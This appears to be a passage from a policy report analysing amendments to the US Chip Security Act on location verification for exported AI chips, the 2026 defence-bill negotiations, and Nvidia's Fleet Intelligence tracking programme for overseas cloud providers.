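| Limit on the requirement | Techniques already feasible | Also "to the maximum extent practicable" | Also only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Assessment of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It "shall" require them | It "may" require them | It "may" require them |
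| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule "includes" a duty to report chips that a check fails to clear | The final rule "may include" that duty |
| Government record of chips | Optional | Optional | Optional |

### Audits in place of location checks

A draft of 15 July 2025, which the House Rules Committee published with its edits visible, was the first to list site audits as an accepted mechanism. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, which better fits an inspection. The mechanism still had to implement location verification, but by March 2026 the main requirement no longer mentioned location verification.

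Some news reports are out of date. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) says the proposal would require location trackers on some chips. Under the June text, Commerce could require trackers or choose something else.

The June amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could require pings from a new cloud company in Johor, accept an attestation from a large American cloud company such as Google that it still controls its chips, and send auditors to an offline government data centre that pings cannot reach. This would concentrate verification where diversion is most likely.

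The drawback is that Commerce could satisfy the law with a weak method. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler who knew the date could prepare for the visit. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case illustrate this. Commerce could require surprise visits by rule, since the text doesn't forbid them, but it would not have to.

The June text also accepts "audits or inventories" without specifying who must conduct them. An owner's inventory might therefore qualify, although a dishonest owner could falsify it. The best safeguard is the requirement that any mechanism enable "reliable verification". A critic could argue that an unchecked inventory is not reliable, but Commerce would decide, and the amendment limits companies' and critics' ability to challenge that decision in court.

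The bill would also now let more companies attest. The July 2025 version limited that option to companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. The June text adds any entity that Commerce considers reliable, which could include a trusted foreign cloud company. However, the condition on keeping continuous and secure control of the chips mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a foreign company would have to meet it.

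### What counts as the wrong place

The bill as introduced treated a chip as misplaced if it was outside the location given in its licence application or with a different user. The 2026 versions cover only illegal diversion to a destination of concern. A chip licensed for Singapore that turned up in Thailand would have triggered a report under the original bill, but would not necessarily do so now.

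This fits the technology better, because showing that a chip is outside China takes far fewer landmark servers than confirming its city. It also spares honest companies from reporting every move between their own data centres. But smugglers often send chips through a third country first, so a system that detects only arrival in China would miss an unexplained move from Singapore to Thailand, which might be the last warning before the chips reach China.

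The June amendment also applies the bill to fewer products and companies. It excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, along with ordinary CPUs and most networking chips. Manufacturers such as TSMC, which make chips that other companies design, would be exempt from the requirements for security mechanisms, though Commerce could still demand information from them. These exclusions remove a lot of paperwork and probably do little to weaken the bill, since most of the smuggled computing power is in data-centre GPUs.

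### A longer schedule

The July 2025 draft doubled the main deadline to one year. It also moved the assessment of further mechanisms from one year after enactment to two, but the report on the assessment's results was still due after one year, apparently by oversight. The June 2026 text corrects this.

If the president signed the June version in mid-December 2026, the schedule would be roughly as follows:

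1. By mid-July 2027, Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose, what they would cost and where they might justify looser export rules.
2. By mid-September 2027, it publishes proposed regulations for comment.
3. By mid-December 2027, the requirement takes effect and Commerce issues a final rule.
4. By December 2028, it completes the first assessment of enhancements, and may require them up to two years later.

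Stronger mechanisms might therefore not be required until December 2030, a year later than under the original schedule if it had started on the same day. Rehman considers even the first deadline dangerously late, given how fast AI is advancing, and wants the public to press Commerce to move sooner. The department could do so, since the schedule sets only the latest allowed dates.

The extra six months for the main requirement seem reasonable because they give companies time to comply once they know what Commerce will accept. Congress has caused a much longer delay by spending more than 18 months on the bill.

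A less noticed change, which could matter more, affects how much verification the bill requires. The committee version required it "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version requires it only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report. This partly answers the trade associations, who had asked for a technical review before any mandate. But if the department is unenthusiastic about the law, it could limit what it has to require by recommending very little.

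### From "shall" to "may"

The main requirement is still mandatory. The change from "shall" to "may" applies to enhancements Commerce might identify later, such as better protection against tampering.

This change gives chip companies some protection, because a finding that a technique is appropriate no longer leads automatically to a mandate. Officials can also be more candid in the study, since they could call a technique promising without having to impose it on every exporter within two years.

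Supporters have defended software pings as an imperfect first step. The original bill would have required Commerce to adopt a stronger method if it found a suitable one, but the amended version leaves that choice to a future administration. The two-year limit was originally a deadline for Commerce to carry out this duty, and now seems to mark when its permission to act expires. The annual reassessments that follow might renew that permission, though the text does not settle this.

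The July 2025 draft also included possible faster licensing from Commerce for chips with enhanced mechanisms, as an incentive for companies. The June amendment still requires the department to develop incentives and recommend where export rules could be looser, but it no longer mentions faster licences. Foreign buyers deciding whether to accept a location check would probably have valued them.

### Reports and records

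The original bill required licence holders to report diversion if they came across credible information about it. The committee version instead required the final rule to include a duty to notify BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify the result or repair the mechanism.

The committee text was much stricter in one respect, because a chip's failure to respond to a check would eventually have to be reported. Suppose a front company in Malaysia buys 5,000 chips, sends them to China unopened and never connects them to the internet. Under the original text, the exporter might have had no credible information to report. Under the committee text, if Commerce required a check soon after delivery, all 5,000 chips would fail it and would have to be reported once the time for repairs had run out.

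By June the duty had become optional, something the final rule "may include". This was probably the most damaging concession. The committee version already allowed time to investigate before reporting, which addressed any concern Commerce might have about a flood of reports on congested connections. If Commerce leaves the duty out, a failed check could stay in a company's files, and the company would have a commercial reason not to look into it.

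The record-keeping provision has moved slightly in the other direction. Commerce could always choose whether to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Originally it could demand the information only from companies with a licence or other authorisation. The June version lets it ask anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. That would help investigators follow a chip through several resales, where they often lose track of it. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty on AI. A compulsory record would be more useful to investigators, but it would also create the central list of chip locations that worries security experts.

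The options in the June text arguably allow very different rules. Commerce could require frequent pings, automatic reports of failures and a full registry, or it could require a scheduled yearly audit, keep no record and never ask to see the results.

The Commerce Department can also waive any of the requirements if it finds that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips not subject to the requirements. It must give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but allowed a waiver only after the department had tried extending US rules to the foreign chips. A waiver would be useful if Huawei eventually had plenty of good chips to export, and the conditions make one hard to justify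 before then.

### Who asked for the changes

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill "benefits from both the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback." He did not say which changes came from the administration and which came from industry.

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines, but offers no evidence. The industry's best-known public statements cannot have been the cause, because they came after the draft of 15 July 2025, which already contained the one-year deadline, the audits and the rule about kill switches. The seven trade associations sent their letter six days after that draft, and the Semiconductor Industry Association issued its own statement the following March. Companies may well have made the same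 requests in private before July, since someone gave Huizenga industry feedback.

The later changes are harder to explain. Huizenga's August 2025 amendment still used "shall" for further mechanisms, so the switch to "may" came between then and March 2026. Industry would have wanted the switch, but the Commerce Department might have too, since agencies usually prefer being allowed to do something to being required to do it. The reporting duty became optional in the three months after the committee vote, with no public explanation.

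### The committee vote and the cost estimate

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote that afternoon, but the bill's official action record, as copied by wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, gives a recorded vote of 42 to 0. Both may be right, because a committee chairman can announce the result of a voice vote and then hold a recorded vote on the same bill later. The action record is the better source for the final result, and neither account mentions any opposition.

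The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support for location tracking than it appears. The text members voted for allowed audits and attestations, and both the administration and industry had helped shape it. Still, Republicans and Democrats rarely agree so completely on a measure that the country's most valuable chip company opposes.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) then estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to carry out the bill, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That list does not include investigating chips that fail a check, which would probably be the largest task if the system works. Congress would have to approve the money separately.

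The estimate gives little information about the cost to companies. CBO does not count conditions on an export licence as a federal mandate, because nobody is entitled to a licence. It counted only the requirement that companies without licences provide information, which it expected to cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. The estimate therefore excludes what licensed exporters would pay for landmark servers, audits and staff time.

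CBO also expects BIS to deny more export licences under the bill. The sponsors had predicted that location checks would allow larger shipments to partner countries. Both could happen if BIS refused more doubtful buyers and approved more verified ones, but CBO's forecast gives some support to sellers who expect the bill to reduce their sales.

### The GAIN AI Act

Even after a unanimous committee vote, a bill must still pass the full House and Senate, where most bills never reach a vote. A bill can also become law as part of the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Huizenga had already tried this with the Chip Security Act in August 2025, but that year's defence bill became law without it.

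A better-supported chip measure failed at the same time. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in the defence bill it passed in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, arguing that no American buyers lacked chips, and White House officials urged Congress to reject it. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text they published that December. President Trump announced the H200 sales to China the same week.

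That precedent shows that a chip provision is most vulnerable when the House and Senate reconcile their defence bills. Each chamber writes its own bill, and a small group of senior members then negotiates a single text. They can drop a provision without a separate vote on it, and the two chambers usually have to accept or reject the result as a whole. A company or president that dislikes a provision therefore does best to object before the final text appears.

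### Three bills in one package

In 2026 the Chip Security Act travelled with two other bills. Chow reported in July that members of Congress were moving to put all three into the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Each deals with a different source of computing power for China:

- The AI Overwatch Act restricts legal sales. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that it would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more oversight of chip exports.
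- The MATCH Act restricts the machines China needs to make its own chips. Its full name, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, refers to bringing allies' rules into line with American ones. The text in Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, bases this on the advantage that the United States and its allies hold in chipmaking equipment and software.
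- The Chip Security Act is meant to expose illegal diversion.

The combination makes sense as policy. If the law blocked legal sales of Blackwell chips to China, smuggled ones would be worth more there, and detecting diversion would matter more. If the MATCH Act slowed Chinese chipmaking, Huawei would have fewer chips to offer foreign buyers who disliked American location checks.

The package has both helped and endangered the location bill politically. The AI Overwatch Act directly threatens Nvidia's future sales, so it attracts opposition that a site-audit requirement alone would not. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, including the AI Overwatch Act. AMD had said little publicly about location checks, so this suggests it was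 more active in private, at least on the wider package.

Opponents also objected to using the defence bill at all. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, argued that Congress should pass the defence bill without measures that could harm the AI chip industry. The Information Technology Industry Council had made a similar request in September, and Anthropic left the group over it. The procedural objection is fair, because negotiators attach complicated trade rules to a huge bill that members can hardly vote against. It is weaker for the Chip Security Act, which had been public for over a year and had gone through a committee.

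By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The outcome then depended on negotiations between the two chambers.

### The White House

The administration has supported location verification more clearly than a law requiring it. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for exploring the idea, and Huizenga says the administration gave technical assistance on the bill. But departments routinely help Congress draft bills that the president has not endorsed, so the help does not show that Trump would welcome a mandate.

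Export controls have also been part of Trump's dealings with Beijing. When he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren held a news conference to press him on them, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A president would have less to offer in such talks if a ban were written into law than if he could change the licensing policy himself. That gives the White House a stronger reason to resist the AI Overwatch Act than the Chip Security Act, which would leave Commerce in charge.

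The politics shifted in November. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing anger at Nvidia in both parties, with many Republicans signalling support for tighter export rules.

The White House also shifted somewhat toward tighter controls. On 29 November, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, told CNN that the government would tighten controls if chips had reached China and that sales of the next generation would face more rigorous procedures, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). But Hassett was describing what the administration might do on its own, and he did not commit it to accepting any of the three bills.

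Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants more defence spending and money for the war in Iran. A veto therefore seems unlikely, but the White House defeated the GAIN AI Act without one, as the act was dropped before the defence bill reached the president. Even if Trump signed the Chip Security Act, his Commerce Department would not have to write a strict rule.

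### The position on 4 December 2026

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on 3 December, the day Huang testified before the committee. His support mattered because the committee oversees export controls in the Senate, and negotiators normally seek its agreement before adding such measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had not previously signalled support for the measures.

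According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the package, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. That puts the Chip Security Act in a stronger position than the GAIN AI Act was in at the same point a year earlier.

The location bill was still not certain to pass. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65% chance that "at least a couple" of the measures would pass, and expected concessions. He gave Marketplace that estimate as Scott's endorsement was emerging, so he may not have taken it into account. The estimate also covers the group of measures rather than the location bill alone. A deal could keep the location bill and drop the AI Overwatch Act, or do the reverse.

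As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final defence bill, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it follows Huizenga's June amendment. The reporting clause is the first to check, because if the final rule only "may include" a duty to report failed checks, BIS might never hear about them.

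## What changed when Nvidia began checking chip locations itself?

On 30 November 2026, while Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. Nvidia had introduced the software a year earlier as an optional tool for running data centres efficiently, and had avoided saying whether it could help against smuggling.

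### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent reads the server's power use, temperature, workload level, faults and software versions, and sends this data to a service that Nvidia hosts. Customers see the results on a dashboard. In May 2026, Nvidia made the service generally available for free and released the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

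The agent can read data but cannot change how a chip works. As Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes, Nvidia therefore could not switch off smuggled GPUs it found in China, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

The dashboard's geographical labels are not evidence of location, because customers assign them by hand. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, new machines appear as "Unassigned", and the customer sorts them into "compute zones", which might be data centres or countries. A server moved from Johor to Shenzhen would stay in the Johor zone until the customer changed the label.

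Nvidia estimates a chip's real location from signal delays, much as a ping-based check does. According to The Standard, people familiar with the feature told Reuters in December 2025 that it also used the GPUs' confidential computing functions, which protect data and let a chip prove its identity.

Nvidia verifies a GPU's identity through attestation. Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the GPU signs measurements of its state with a key on the chip. A separate Nvidia service checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but does not show where it is. To prove location, the chip's signature has to be part of the timed reply, as in the original ping protocol. Nvidia does not explain in its release post or user guide whether its service works that way.

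A larger gap is that Nvidia supports attestation only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Its Hopper chips, which include the H100, H20 and H200, can use the rest of the service. Engineers demonstrated a ping-based check on an H100 in 2025, so the limit probably lies in Nvidia's service rather than in the hardware.

### Foster's account of what Nvidia said in private

Representative Foster, who co-leads the House bill, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the bill's location requirements. Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), gives their reaction when technical safeguards came up as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the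 magazine's request to confirm the account, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) also reports. Foster is therefore the only source for the account, and he wants the bill to pass.

The account is still believable, because Nvidia had already built a tool that could indicate which country a chip was in. It is less clear how much the company was conceding. The amended bill accepts site audits and company attestations, so an exporter might be able to comply without checking any chips remotely. The remark is so significant only if Nvidia's representatives meant remote checks, as the context suggests. Foster did not ask them why the company was not using such tools voluntarily.

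Nvidia was still playing down the problem in public. When the magazine asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company avoided a direct answer and said that the diversion governments and journalists had found was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips supply about a third of that computing power.

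Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a valid licence before they could connect. That gives Nvidia another reason to show that location checks are enough.

### How the option became a requirement

Nvidia's first step was in Southeast Asia. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Providers that did not want partner status could apparently still refuse to enrol.

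Over the following weeks, Nvidia came under much more pressure from the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US authorities suspect of smuggling GPUs to China. Megaspeed says the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence, and has hired outside lawyers to investigate them. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect the former executive of being a Chinese spy, but nobody has proved this.

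Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. The board said that an independent investigation would continue and that senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

The Commerce Department halted an inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia became involved, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a New York Times report. If true, this is a strong argument against letting a chipmaker decide which of its customers deserve investigation.

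Nvidia announced the wider requirement a week after Huang's return. It described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to confirm which chips they have, and where, "for BIS audits". That wording suggests that providers would show BIS their results during an audit, not send them automatically. Nvidia said it would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. By the company's count, Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

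Nvidia gave no start date, as Voltgrid News noted, and did not say whether the requirement would apply to chips it had already sold. It was also unclear whether "non-US" referred to a provider's headquarters or to the location of its data centres. If it referred to headquarters, an American neocloud with servers in Malaysia might be exempt.

Three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips in them. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by asking whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott endorsed the three chip bills that day and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government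 had let Huang put national security at risk. A programme that Nvidia designed and runs was unlikely to satisfy senators who doubted Nvidia's word.

### Nvidia's programme and the bill compared

The table compares the programme, as Nvidia announced it, with Huizenga's June 2026 amendment.

| | Nvidia's programme | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nvidia chips at non-US neoclouds | Exported data-centre AI chips from any maker, whoever buys them |
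| Resistance to tampering | Attestation on the two newest generations only | Any method that Commerce considers reliable |
| Operator | Nvidia | Commerce's choice |
| Duty to report failed checks | None announced | Optional for Commerce to impose |
| Permanence | Nvidia can change or end it | Law, which Commerce can waive under strict conditions |

Nvidia sensibly started with neoclouds. They include the front cloud companies in CNAS's model of smuggling, and Megaspeed is the type of company the programme covers, whether or not the allegations against it are true. But most of the shell companies that buy from resellers would not count as neoclouds, and the programme would not cover AMD's chips.

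Nvidia may also struggle to enforce the requirement on neoclouds that buy its chips inside other companies' servers. Bloomberg reported, for example, that Megaspeed bought chips from Super Micro. Nvidia would need server makers to pass the requirement on to these buyers and to share the chips' serial numbers.

With those numbers, Nvidia could compare how many chips each provider had bought with how many it had enrolled, though it has not committed to doing so. A provider that bought 10,000 chips and enrolled only 6,000 would have to explain where the other 4,000 were, even if it had turned inspectors away. This comparison could be the most useful part of the programme, because it needs no precise timing and would reveal chips that nobody ever switched on.

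**Resistance to tampering.** The agent runs on a server that the customer controls, so the customer can stop or alter it, and the public source code makes altering it easier. Tampering would do little harm if the chip itself signed the timed reply, because the agent would only be passing messages. Without such attestation, an altered agent on an ordinary computer in Johor might be able to pose as an H200.

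Customers can also choose how long the service keeps their data. The default is 365 days, but a dishonest provider could presumably shorten that and leave auditors little data to check. Nvidia could easily fix this by setting a minimum period for providers subject to the requirement.

The bill is not necessarily stronger on this point, because Commerce could either require signed, timed replies from every chip or accept an owner's inventory, which would be much easier to falsify than anything in Nvidia's system.

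Nvidia would have a conflict of interest because it would sell the chips, run the servers that time the replies and hold the records. CSET's plan would avoid this by using an independent operator. The June amendment does not require one, but it would let Commerce do so. Nvidia could also voluntarily hand the timing servers to an outside operator, which would answer some of the senators' doubts.

If BIS sees the results only during audits, it has to suspect a provider before it learns that the provider's chips have gone missing. That would waste much of the value of a check that can run every day, since investigators would mainly use it to decide where to look.

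The programme could still change Nvidia's behaviour. If a chip's replies suggested that it was in Shenzhen, and Nvidia had that evidence on its servers, the company would find it harder to claim it didn't know. It would have a strong reason to report the chip, though also some reason not to examine the data too closely. A legal duty to report would remove the temptation to look away, but under the June amendment Commerce could leave out such a duty.

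Nvidia can move faster than the government. It extended the requirement from Southeast Asian partners to all non-US neoclouds in less than four weeks, whereas the bill gives Commerce a year to act. But Nvidia could drop the requirement just as quickly if it lost sales or Congress lost interest, while Commerce could not waive the bill's requirements so easily.

In the same announcement, Nvidia supported legislation to give the new rules on remote access a firm legal basis. On smuggling, it said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration.

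The two approaches could be combined. Under the June amendment, Commerce could accept Fleet Intelligence as Nvidia's way of complying, on condition that the company reported failed checks and kept the records for a set period. AMD and other exporters would then need an equivalent system.

### What is left of the feasibility objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, its most valuable member, now plans to impose similar checks on its own customers. Nvidia's plan is better evidence that the requirements are feasible than Foster's recollection of a private conversation, though it does not establish whether they are feasible for other chipmakers or for Nvidia's older chips.

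It also does not meet the demand for adversarial testing. The 100,000 GPUs were in the service before Nvidia announced the wider requirement, so most of their owners probably installed the agent by choice and wanted it to work. Nvidia has not announced any trial in which hired attackers try to fool it, as smugglers would want to.

Nvidia could use the existing fleet to estimate the other missing number, the rate of false alarms. It could time the replies of GPUs whose locations it had confirmed by inspection, then publish how often the timing put them in the wrong country. BIS could then base a rule on a measured rate.

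### How customers have reacted

When Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, it was the kind of optional, user-controlled software that the company's security chief, David Reber, had defended in 2025. Non-US neoclouds will soon have to run it.

They will also have to share more data than a ping would reveal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that companies like Nvidia already collect far more invasive data from customers than location verification requires. It notes that patterns in power use could reveal when a customer is training AI models. Fleet Intelligence records power use, so a provider in Frankfurt might have to send an American company data that hints at its tenants' work, while a nearby American competitor was exempt. If customers object, it may be hard to tell whether they object to the location check, the other data collection or the unequal treatment.

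Nvidia has more to lose from a collapse of foreign trust than anyone else, and it presumably knows its customers well. Its decision to check chip locations itself suggests that it doesn't expect many of them to leave. But it was under heavy political pressure, so it may have judged that a hostile Congress would hurt it more than losing some orders.

Few reactions have been published. One of the clearest came from Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to use the tool would help get customers approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". He was more worried about BIS's new licensing rules, which he feared would delay customers who had already passed background checks and end up "vilifying an entire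 region".

This fits the supporters' prediction that buyers will accept location checks in return for faster approval. But Rudometkin's willingness was conditional, and BIS has not promised faster approval to anyone who uses Fleet Intelligence. Rudometkin also sells hardware, so he has a reason to welcome anything that helps get orders approved.

Chuan Li, chief scientific officer of the cloud company Lambda, had earlier praised the tool's alerts and reports in Nvidia's own release post. His endorsement is even weaker evidence of trust, because Lambda is American and he was talking about finding faulty hardware.

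Firms that rent chips from neoclouds may be harder to satisfy than the neoclouds. The German article *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) advised these tenants on the day of the announcement about what they should clarify. A neocloud that has spent millions on Nvidia hardware has little choice but to install the agent. Its tenants can move to another provider when their contracts end, so any loss of trust might show up first in cancelled rentals rather than in Nvidia's sales.
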